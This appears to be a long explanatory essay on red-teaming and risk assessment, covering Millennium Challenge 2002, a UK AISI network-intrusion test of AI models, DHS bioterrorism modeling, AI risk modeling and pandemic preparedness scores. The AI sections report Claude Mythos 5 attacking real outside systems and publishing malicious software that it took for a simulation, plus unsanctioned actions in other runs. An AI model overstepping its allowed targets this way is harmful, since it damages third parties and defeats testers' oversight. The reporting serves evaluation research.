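The attack exposed a weakness in Blue's plan, at least under the simulation's assumptions. It could not show how often such an attack would succeed, because it happened only once, under unusual conditions. The controllers had moved the fleet into the gulf during a jump in the scenario's calendar. This prevented Red from harassing the ships on the way, but it also put them within reach of the attack.

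From July 29 the exercise director sent instructions to Red's units without going through Van Riper. Red's air defenses had to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and the controllers planned to switch off any defenses that survived so that paratroopers could land. The director also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. When Blue's planners found they could not muster enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers gave Blue his location every day until his scheduled death on August 9.

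The database also got credit for information it had not supplied. On August 1, Blue's commander cited a planned special forces raid as a sign that Operational Net Assessment worked. But Van Riper writes that the intelligence for the raid had come directly from the control group, and that staff later reworked the operation to connect it to the database.

### Protecting a result or finishing an exercise

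Van Riper concluded that the controllers had scripted the exercise toward a Blue victory, and that it was credible only as training. On this reading, the command protected its concept from the test. The command developed the concept, ran the exercise and wrote the final report, which calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". The magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" the new concepts. Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002) reported that General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the exercise to affect doctrine, training policy and organization more than anything before it.

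A more charitable reading is that the organizers had other work to finish. Live forces were due to maneuver at nine sites. *Expeditionary Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the Air Force had added its own experiment to the exercise. The command was also assessing 20 smaller initiatives, such as a system for planning missions on the way to the battlefield. Ending the exercise in its first week would have wasted most of this work. Many limits on Red also had practical causes. Red could not start major attacks at night because the exercise had too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. The controllers didn't let Red shoot down a transport plane because the computer that handled Blue's deployment schedule was short of memory and could not rerun the schedule.

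These constraints are a good reason to restart a game, but not to treat the second result as a test of the concept. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command acknowledged, in its own review, constraining free play so that Blue would win. The organizers could have recorded the first battle as a finding and run the rest openly as training. In an interview reproduced in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), Van Riper said he was angry about the money, but angrier that the military was passing an unvalidated idea on to its operational forces.

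The scripting also destroyed evidence that the command could have used. Van Riper gave three possible reasons Blue could not muster enough force for the islands: the designers had made Red too strong, the database had failed to direct Blue's attacks well, or the simulation had undercounted Red's losses. More free play might have shown which was right, which a scripted surrender could not do. The Air Force commander in the exercise praised stealth aircraft for breaking through Red's air defenses, but any strikes made after those defenses were ordered to switch on their radars are weak evidence that stealth aircraft can do so.

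### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

One successful attack by a red team shows that the system has a flaw. If every attack fails, the system may be sound, or the team may have lacked the skill, time or permission to try the right attack. By the rule of three, a long run of independent failures gives a low upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks, but a real enemy would look for a different kind of attack.

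With two teams, an evaluator can at least estimate how many flaws remain by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws in a plan and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 flaws, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws there are, its 15 are half of the total:

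N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain unfound.

The estimate of unfound flaws is rough because the counts are so small. It would have been 2 if the teams had found 12 flaws in common, and 10 or 11 if they had found 8.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy for a given team to find. Suppose the plan has 20 more flaws that neither team has the skill to notice. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 5, but the true number of unfound flaws would be 25. The estimate is also too low when hard flaws can be found but are unlikely to be. If each team finds 80% of 20 easy flaws and 10% of 40 hard ones, each will find about 20, with about 13 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 30 instead of 60. Both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, and the large overlap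 makes their search look more complete than it was.

Shared rules have the same effect as shared blind spots. Two red teams forbidden to attack at night will both miss every flaw that appears only at night. The error can go the other way if the teams divide the work, since the small overlap in their findings then makes the estimate too high. It is safer to keep looking because of a large estimate than to stop because of a small one. The count also weights all flaws equally, from a spelling mistake in an order to a flaw that could lose a fleet.

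### An AI attacker on an undefended network

A recent test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, shows how much a clean record depends on who is attacking. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether AI models could break into it without human help. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the network and worked with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier test networks, but not in this one.

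OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. If AISI had tested only the older model, it would have had no sign that an AI could get in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its chance of success on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they don't measure what share of real companies it could break into. Results can vary a lot between targets. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, got very different results from two recent red-team exercises.

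AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the runs measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's median time of 15.4 hours could give staff at a real company a chance to notice it and cut off its access. The test showed that the model can find and follow a route, but not that it can do so unnoticed. To measure that, AISI would need to put trained defenders on the network and count how often the model finished before they stopped it.

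Many real companies are also less secure than Zero Energy, which followed many of the recommended practices. The result may therefore overstate the danger to a well-guarded company, but it is no reason for a poorly guarded company to feel safe.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In Millennium Challenge, everyone knew that the war was simulated. An AI system may have to work out for itself whether a situation is simulated, and it can be wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of outside organizations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, published malicious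 software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the model could have recognized that the system was real. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the system to be real for only about 1% of its actions.

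The researchers replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model said they were real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. It gave up its original route only when told outright in a message that the target was on the public internet. A model's statements about its situation are therefore a poor guide to its actions. Anthropic had relied too much on such statements in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

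Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models seem safer, but in every harmful run the model's output had correctly described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. The runs therefore can't show how often the same models would cause harm when that description is wrong, as Mythos 5's was in the original incident.

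The same problem would affect an AI that advises leaders in a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that it recommends escalation in 5% of the crises it treats as simulated and in 30% of those it treats as real. If it treats nine out of ten test crises as simulated, the testers will see a rate of

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

If the adviser treats nine out of ten real crises as real, its rate in real crises will be 27.5%. If the 5% and 30% were swapped, the adviser would look reckless in tests but be fairly restrained in reality. Testers can't correct for this unless they know whether the adviser treats each situation as real. The same problem makes it hard to interpret war games in which language models play national leaders.

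More realistic tests would help, but a simulated crisis that can fool an AI adviser might also fool an officer who sees the adviser's warnings, as NORAD's test scenario briefly did in 1979.

### What a red team needs

A red team should not answer to the people whose plan it attacks, and neither should the controllers who decide whether its attacks succeed. In Millennium Challenge, the exercise director and Blue's senior mentor ended up setting the conditions for Red. Anthropic has a better arrangement for its incidents, at least on paper. Its agreement with METR, an outside evaluator, gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

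Freedom of action is harder to arrange, because some limits are necessary. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. In separate AISI tests that deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Organizers should therefore state the limits in advance and enforce them by isolating the test from real systems. Within those limits, the red team should be free to choose its own methods and to win. An exercise also does not test the methods it bans, so if Red may not use chemical weapons, a Blue victory is not evidence that Blue could cope with them.

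Before the exercise starts, the organizers should write down which results would count against the plan, including one that would make them drop it. If they have to restart, they should keep the first result in the record, along with every order that overrode the red team and the reason for it. The red team should also be able to send its own unedited report to whoever will decide on the plan. For an AI system, the report should give the number of failed and successful attempts, the version tested, any safeguards switched off, and any signs that the model had identified the scenario as a test.

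## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and attackers who adapt

A red team can find an attack that planners missed, but it cannot tell officials how to divide a limited budget among many possible attacks. That requires estimates of how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model to produce these estimates for bioterrorism. Two years later an expert committee advised against using it, largely because the terrorists in the model never reacted to American defenses. Researchers who model AI-enabled attacks now face much the same problem.

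### How the assessment worked

A 2004 presidential directive told DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. The 2006 assessment covered 28 biological agents. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied its probabilities, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

DHS used an event tree, a diagram that splits a scenario into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. Engineers use event trees to study nuclear reactors, where a step might be whether a pump starts. In the DHS tree, some steps were choices by the terrorists, and others were opportunities for the authorities to detect or stop the attack.

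The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains how the assessment calculated the risk from each agent. Each path through the tree was a scenario, and the computer multiplied the probabilities along the path to get the scenario's probability. It then multiplied that probability by the expected number of deaths, which came from separate models, and added up the results for all the scenarios involving each agent. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion but might kill tens of thousands of people. The largest tree contained nearly 193,000 scenarios.

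For each branch, the experts gave a range of probabilities, and the computer drew 500 versions of each agent's tree from these ranges. The main result was a chart that ranked the agents by expected deaths, with an uncertainty range for each. DHS rescaled the figures so that the average risks of all the agents added up to 1, so readers could compare agents but could not see how many deaths to expect.

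### The committee's objections

DHS asked the National Academies to review the assessment, and their committee published its report, *A Call for Change*, in 2008. The committee's main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like the failure of a pump. Terrorists study defenses and change their plans, so the committee thought the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists discovered that an agent was far more harmful than they had believed, the DHS model would predict more deaths per attack, but the probability that terrorists chose that agent would stay the same.

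Parnell and colleagues, five of the committee's members, argued that the method would also have failed to flag the attacks of September 11, 2001. They said experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to planes as weapons, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing, because a low probability for one exact scenario can be correct, and the tree adds up thousands of scenarios. The method's more serious fault is that the probabilities stay the same when the defenses change.

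The National Academies committee also criticized the rescaling. Suppose that better detectors and faster quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. Each agent's share of the total would be the same as before, so no figure in the chart would change. The rescaling could hide mistakes too. If terrorists have carried out one attack, and each further attempt succeeds with probability r until the authorities stop them, the expected number of attacks is

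1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9, this is 10. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and a later correction gave 91. In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) admitted the error but said it did not affect the results, because they showed only relative risk. That is a weak defense, since the chart would look the same whether the country should expect one attack or ten.

Much of the model's detail was not based on data. The disease models needed figures that nobody had measured for many of the agents, and Parnell and colleagues said this created an illusion of precision. The committee also thought the probability ranges were unnecessary. If experts think a branch is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 30%, the expected deaths are the same as if they had said 20%. DHS replied that without the ranges, officials would have taken the ranking as exact. Both points are reasonable,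 because a single probability can be enough to calculate expected deaths but doesn't show how uncertain the ranking is.

The National Academies committee concluded that the assessment "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until DHS had corrected its faults. It wanted a simpler tree, full documentation, estimates of economic losses as well as deaths, and an independent technical panel. It also wanted DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who pursue goals.

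### An example with two targets

Invented numbers show how much the main objection can matter. Suppose that an attack is certain, and that experts give a 60% chance that it hits target A, where the loss would be 100, and a 40% chance that it hits target B, where the loss would be 80. The expected loss is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92

The government then protects A, which cuts the loss there to 20. An event tree with fixed probabilities now gives

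0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44

An attacker who sees the defenses and always chooses the more damaging attack would have hit A before and will now hit B. The protection therefore reduces the loss only from 100 to 80, although it seems to have removed more than half of the expected loss.

The fixed tree can also lead to the wrong choice of measure. Suppose the government could spend the same money on improving its emergency response, which would cut the loss at both targets by a quarter, to 75 and 60. The fixed tree gives an expected loss of 69 for this option, so protecting A looks much better. But improving the response is the better choice against an attacker who adapts, because it limits the loss to 75.

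### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, describes several alternatives. The simplest keeps the event tree but turns each terrorist choice into a decision, so that the computer picks the branch with the greatest expected damage. Another splits the problem into three decisions:

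minimum over d of [ maximum over a of ( minimum over m of L(d, a, m) ) ]

Here L is the loss. The government first chooses its defenses, d, knowing that the attacker will see them. The attacker then chooses the most damaging attack, a. Finally the government limits the damage with a response, m, using whatever it bought earlier.

The committee also proposed using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It can show, for example, how much secrecy is worth. Suppose that the government can protect either target, cutting the loss there to 20, and can hide which one it has chosen. If it protects A with probability p, the expected loss from an attack on A is 100 − 80p, and from an attack on B it is 20 + 60p. The attacker gains nothing by preferring either target when

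100 − 80p = 20 + 60p

This gives p = 4/7. The expected loss is then about 54 whichever target the attacker picks, compared with 80 if the government openly protects A.

These calculations all assume that the attacker wants to cause the greatest loss. Adversarial risk analysis also treats the attacker's aims as uncertain. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the attacker wants the greatest loss and a 30% chance that he will hit A regardless, because of what it symbolizes. If the government openly protects A, the expected loss is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62.

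| Assumption about the attacker | No new measure | Protect A | Better response at both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 92 | 44 | 69 |
| Always picks the greater loss | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| 70% chance of picking the greater loss, 30% of hitting A regardless | 100 | 62 | 75 |

When the attacker's aims are uncertain, protecting A is again the better measure. Improving the response is better only if the chance that the attacker wants the greatest loss is above about 92%.

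### The department's reply and what came next

DHS accepted that it should explore other models but objected to the criticism of its existing one. It argued that a model of terrorists' decisions has to include the consequences they expect, which may differ greatly from the real ones. DHS said that even the US government, after years of work on consequence models, could not always predict the effects of an attack. It added that nobody had data on what effects terrorists expected, and that terrorists' aims were hard to express as a quantity to maximize.

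The National Academies committee answered that assuming the worst is conservative, because the country will lose less than the model predicts if terrorists want something other than the greatest loss. That is true of the predicted loss, but the assumption can still lead to the wrong choice of defense. In the last row of the table, a government that assumed the worst would choose the better response, with an expected loss of 75, when protecting A would have reduced the expected loss to 62.

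DHS also said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they supplied the probabilities. They may well have, but they were judging how terrorists would act against the defenses of the time. DHS would have had to ask the analysts again to evaluate a new defense. According to the 2023 National Academies study of nuclear risk, analysts can use probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes event trees, to explore interactions between adaptive adversaries. The fault in 2006 was therefore keeping the tree's probabilities fixed when the defenses changed, not using a tree.

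DHS also cited in support a simpler scoring method it had run in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence against large calculation errors. But if both methods relied on the same beliefs about terrorists, any mistake in those beliefs would affect both.

DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later versions. The 2008 version added indirect economic losses and environmental and agricultural effects, but it kept the basic method and still reported relative risk. According to a working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), by 2011 the bioterrorism model was one part of an Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks and still used probabilistic risk assessment.

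Officials made little use of the results. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004. Officials had used the assessments directly in only two of 12 response plans, and for two other plans, officials said they did not know the assessments existed. GAO recommended written guidance on when to use them, but by 2016 DHS had put the guidance on hold and was instead working on a tool to estimate how much risk each of 102 programs could remove. Such a tool would need to model how attackers respond, or it would overstate the value of a program that only moves an attack elsewhere.

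### Estimating the risk from AI-enabled attacks

Regulators now want similar estimates for AI. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two proposed methods. Both methods' lead authors helped write the report, so it is not an outside review, but it discusses the methods' weaknesses openly.

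Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proposed a method with six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a kind of attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that analysts can estimate, such as how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much harm they do if they succeed.
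3. Use historical data to estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts, or AI systems simulating experts, how much a system with those scores would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws repeatedly from the experts' ranges and produces a range for the yearly damage.

Barrett and colleagues applied this to cyberattacks. They used a public catalog of attackers' techniques to divide each attack into steps, and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the harm. As an invented example, suppose that 50 attackers each make four attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed and that each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is

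50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million

If AI raises the number of attackers to 60, the attempts to five and the success rate to 8%, the damage becomes

60 × 5 × 0.08 × $2 million = $48 million

Several moderate changes multiplied the damage by 2.4. Barrett and colleagues found that AI increased the estimated risk across the types of attack they modeled, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

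Cyberattacks are common, so these modelers have past data that DHS lacked for bioterrorism. But Jackson and colleagues explain that sources differ widely about the damage and that incident records rarely show whether AI was involved. Attacks without AI will also become harder to find, so it will be difficult to say what AI has added. Test scores also go out of date. A risk estimate based on the older OpenAI model in AISI's Zero Energy test would have been far too low for its successors.

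Most current models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, which can make the result too low. Suppose that an attack has two steps, and that AI will turn out to be either weak or strong at each, with equal probability. The chance of success at a step is 10% if the AI is weak at it and 50% if it is strong, or 30% on average. Multiplying the averages gives a 9% chance of completing both steps. But an AI that is strong at one is likely to be strong at the other. If it is always strong at both or weak at both, the chance is

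(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 13%

The 2008 committee recommended single probabilities, which would leave out this effect. But the effect is hard to include, because a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

Most of these models share the DHS assessment's basic fault of describing one likely attack against one set of defenses. The other method in the workshop report, by Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each probability depends on the causes leading to it. Analysts can include defenses in the network, but its standard form does not allow loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. A simulation of individual attackers and defenders could, but it would need many more uncertain numbers. Analysts could instead rebuild the model often. Workshop participants generally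 thought they should update it when new evidence appears, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on a fixed schedule.

### Checking a model in parts

Analysts can find out which inputs to such a model matter, even though they cannot check its total against a catastrophe that has not happened. In sensitivity analysis, they change one input across its plausible range and see how far the output moves. Suppose that in the cyberattack example with AI, the success rate might be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and the cost of each success from $1.8 million to $2.2 million. Changing the success rate moves the yearly damage from $12 million to $120 million, while changing the cost moves it only from about $43 million to $53 million. More research on the cost would therefore be of little use until someone has a better estimate of the success rate.

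The same technique helps when the attacker's aims are unknown. Officials choosing between the two measures in the table need only judge whether the probability that the attacker wants the greatest loss is above 92%. Sensitivity analysis could also have exposed the problem with the fixed tree. With A protected, raising the probability of an attack on B from 40% to 100% increases the expected loss from 44 to 80. But no change to the inputs would reveal a third target that everyone had overlooked. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat such checks as measures of a model's internal quality, which do not guarantee that it represents the real risk.

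A controlled trial can test an estimate for one step of an attack against observed results. Researchers give some novices access to an AI system and others none, then count how many in each group complete a task that stands in for that step. Suppose experts expected AI to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but in a trial with 100 people in each group, 12 succeed without AI and 18 with it. The difference is six points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 16. The experts' estimate is probably too high for these people and this task, but the trial is too small to show whether AI helped at all.

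Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the new data to the model. Once analysts have used a result to set an input, they can't also use it to test that input. A trial covers only one step, one version of the AI and the kind of people who volunteer. Real attackers may have more skill, time and motivation than the volunteers.

Workshop participants also favored ensembles, sets of models with different structures or assumptions. Weather forecasters combine such models and give more weight to those with a better record of prediction. Modelers of catastrophic attacks have no such record, so an average of their models would be partly arbitrary. An ensemble is more useful for showing where the models disagree. In the table, the expected loss after protecting A ranges from 44 to 80, entirely because the models make different assumptions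 about the attacker. With the better response it ranges only from 69 to 75, so officials can be more confident about what that measure would achieve.

### Low totals and useful rankings

Analysts can model only some of the ways an attack might happen, and every scenario they leave out would add to the total risk. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current results may be lower bounds. This holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, and they could be too high if experts infer too much from a test score.

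A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add no more than $100 million a year in expected damage. If the modeled scenarios alone add up to $150 million, the system is over the limit. If they add up to $50 million, the missing scenarios might still push the total over the limit.

Officials choosing between defenses may not need an accurate estimate of total damage. Suppose one model estimates yearly damage at $50 million and another at $500 million, but both rank faster software updates as preventing the most damage, followed by staff training and then extra backups. If the three cost the same and officials can afford only one, they should choose the updates under either model. The tenfold disagreement would matter if they were deciding whether the updates were worth the price.

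When models agree on a ranking, their agreement is much weaker evidence if they share the assumption that produced it. All models with the fixed probabilities in the table would rank protecting A first, even if one estimated every loss to be ten times as large as another did. They would all be wrong if the attacker could see the defenses and wanted to cause the greatest loss. An ensemble used to choose defenses therefore needs at least one model in which the attacker responds to those defenses.

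## Pandemic preparedness scores and models, before and after COVID-19

Pandemic aids, unlike the bioterrorism model, could be compared with a real event of the kind they covered. COVID-19 began to spread within months of the publication of a detailed score of every country's readiness, and governments used simulations that researchers had written for influenza. Years later, researchers still disagree about how well some of these aids did.

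### A readiness score for 195 countries

The Global Health Security Index came out on October 24, 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, the work took two and a half years and 110 researchers collected the data. A panel of experts from 13 countries advised the project.

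Each country received a score from 0 to 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and social inclusion. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported an average overall score of 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5.

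The scores combine very different things. GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021) lists seven indicators for the American health system, and the category score is their plain average:

(70.5 + 72.2 + 50 + 33.5 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 7 ≈ 75.2

The three perfect scores are for infection control, communication with health workers and the capacity to approve new treatments. The 33.5 is for access to healthcare, where the global average was 55.2. If access had scored zero, the category score would still have been about 70. Excellent infection control in a hospital does little for patients who never get there, but averaging the scores lets strengths like this make up for poor access.

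During the pandemic, NTI's *Risky Business* pointed out that the United States' first-place ranking did not mean it was adequately prepared. It also called COVID-19 a "proof point" for the Index's main finding, that no country was fully prepared. That finding was correct, but almost any serious pandemic would have confirmed it. Researchers therefore tested the ranking, which was easier to prove wrong.

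### Why the best-prepared countries seemed to do worst

The Index did poorly in its first tests. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the Index did not correlate with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that most published tests found the Index had failed. In several of them, countries with higher scores had more deaths.

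The correlation between preparedness scores and deaths depends partly on when researchers stop counting. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared scores with deaths per person in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was +0.52, so better-prepared countries tended to have more deaths. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths.

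How well preparedness scores appear to predict deaths also depends on which deaths get counted. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021 and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. At those rates, a well-prepared country that lost 1,000 people per million would report 750 deaths per million, while a badly prepared one that lost 2,000 would report 180. The better-prepared country would then appear to have about four times the death rate of the other.

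Age has a similar effect. If the virus kills 1% of infected people over 60 and 0.05% of younger ones, a country where a quarter of the infected are over 60 will lose nearly three times as many people per infection as one where 5% are. Richer countries tend to have both older populations and higher scores.

Ledesma and colleagues tried to remove both distortions. They replaced official counts with modeled estimates of all infections and deaths, adjusted the deaths for age, and allowed for income per person. They looked only at the first 300 days, before vaccines were widely available. After these adjustments, a 10% higher score was associated with about 16% fewer deaths at 100 days and about 10% fewer at 300 days, though the second figure was on the edge of statistical significance. The Index's makers would have hoped for this result. One of the study's authors works at NTI, and another, Jennifer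 Nuzzo, spoke for the Index at its launch. The result also relies on modeled deaths, which matters most for the countries that recorded the fewest deaths. If the modelers filled those gaps partly with data on a country's health system, some of the relationship would have come from their assumptions.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided official COVID-19 counts in another way, by comparing all deaths from 2020 to 2024 with the number expected from the 2015 to 2019 trend. They did this for 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher Index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the relationship weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored about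 58 on average and emerging ones about 47, so much of what the Index seemed to predict was the difference between rich and poor countries. Only two of the six categories, early detection and risk environment, were clearly related to excess deaths in 2021, and risk environment mostly describes how well a country works in general.

The sample was small and left out most of the poorest countries, which could hide a real effect. Still, a score that mainly separates rich countries from poor ones is little help to an official who wants to know whether France is better prepared than Germany.

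### Choosing the test after the result

The Index's makers had not stated in 2019 which outcome a high score should predict, by what date, or after which adjustments, so later researchers had to choose. Three measures of deaths, three cutoff dates and two ways of adjusting for wealth give 18 possible tests. If the Index had no predictive value and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one gave a significant result at the usual 5% level. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but having many options still raises the risk of a false positive, even when each choice is sensible. Adjusting for age and under-reporting is clearly right, but it would have been more convincing if the makers had specified it before anyone knew that the unadjusted results were unfavorable.

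The test also covered only one virus, which mostly killed old people, so in that respect the 195 countries are closer to one trial than to 195 separate ones. A virus that killed young adults, or one that spread through water, might have produced a different ranking.

People also disagreed somewhat about what the Index was for. Nuzzo said at the launch that countries could use it to identify gaps and track progress. To test that use, researchers would need to see whether countries that fixed their gaps went on to do better than similar countries that did not. A ranking of death rates doesn't show this. Ledesma and colleagues found that higher-scoring countries recorded a larger share of their infections and deaths, which is fairly direct evidence that the Index captured something about surveillance.

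### CovidSim and the epidemic that nobody allowed to happen

In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson used a simulation, CovidSim, to project that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if nobody did anything about the virus. The program simulates individual people who infect one another at home, at school, at work and elsewhere.

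*Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) points out that CovidSim's developers had adapted it from a program for planning against pandemic influenza. An assurance case is a structured argument, common in safety engineering, that a system is good enough for a particular use. An assurance case for CovidSim would have had to show that the influenza model suited a coronavirus and that its old inputs were still valid. For example, children spread influenza readily, but in March 2020 nobody knew how much they would spread the new virus.

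At first, outsiders could not check the results because they could not see the code, which Ferguson described as "all in my head, completely undocumented". The team later released a tidied version, and Stephen Eglen, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reran it and got results close to those in the Imperial report. His rerun confirmed that the published numbers came from the program. It did not rule out mistakes in the code, which a rerun would repeat, or test whether the simulated epidemic resembled the real one.

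The main study on that second question is *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling and colleagues, 2021). Edeling and colleagues varied the model's inputs and found that its output was most sensitive to 19 of the 940 input parameters. The model could magnify uncertainty in these 19 inputs by up to 300%. They also found that its output matched the observed data poorly, and concluded that the model's structure and the assumed government measures contributed to the problem along with the uncertain inputs.

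The inputs that most affect a pandemic model's results are often the hardest to measure early on. In *Simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic on the social network of Slovenia* (2020), most of the uncertainty about an uncontrolled epidemic came from the inputs for how the virus spreads. When Cornell University modeled whether to reopen its campus, the results were also sensitive to inputs that nobody had measured accurately among students by June 2020, according to *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*.

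When cases grow exponentially, a small error in the estimated doubling time soon becomes a large error in the forecast. If cases double every three days, 100 cases become about 102,000 in 30 days, but if they double every four days, they become about 18,000. Governments have already made their most important decisions by the time an epidemic peaks. Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, fitted curves to infections in Chinese provinces and Italian regions and found that the predictions were very uncertain at first and became much less so after the peak.

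No one could test the projection of 510,000 deaths against the actual death toll, because the British government imposed a lockdown that month and many people had already begun to stay at home. As with other warnings that leaders act on, the lower toll doesn't show whether the projection was right, although defenders of a policy can easily count the difference between the two numbers as lives saved.

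Data from the controlled epidemic only partly solve this. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody takes precautions. If measures cut infectious contacts by a fraction c, the number falls to

R = R₀ × (1 − c)

With R₀ at 3 and a 70% cut, R is 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. With R₀ at 1.5 and a 40% cut, R is also 0.9. The two explanations fit the decline equally well, but they have very different implications for an epidemic without measures. In the simplest model, the share z of people who are eventually infected satisfies

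z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

which gives 94% in the first case and 58% in the second. Data from before the lockdown help to separate the two, but those are the weeks with the fewest tests and the least reliable counts.

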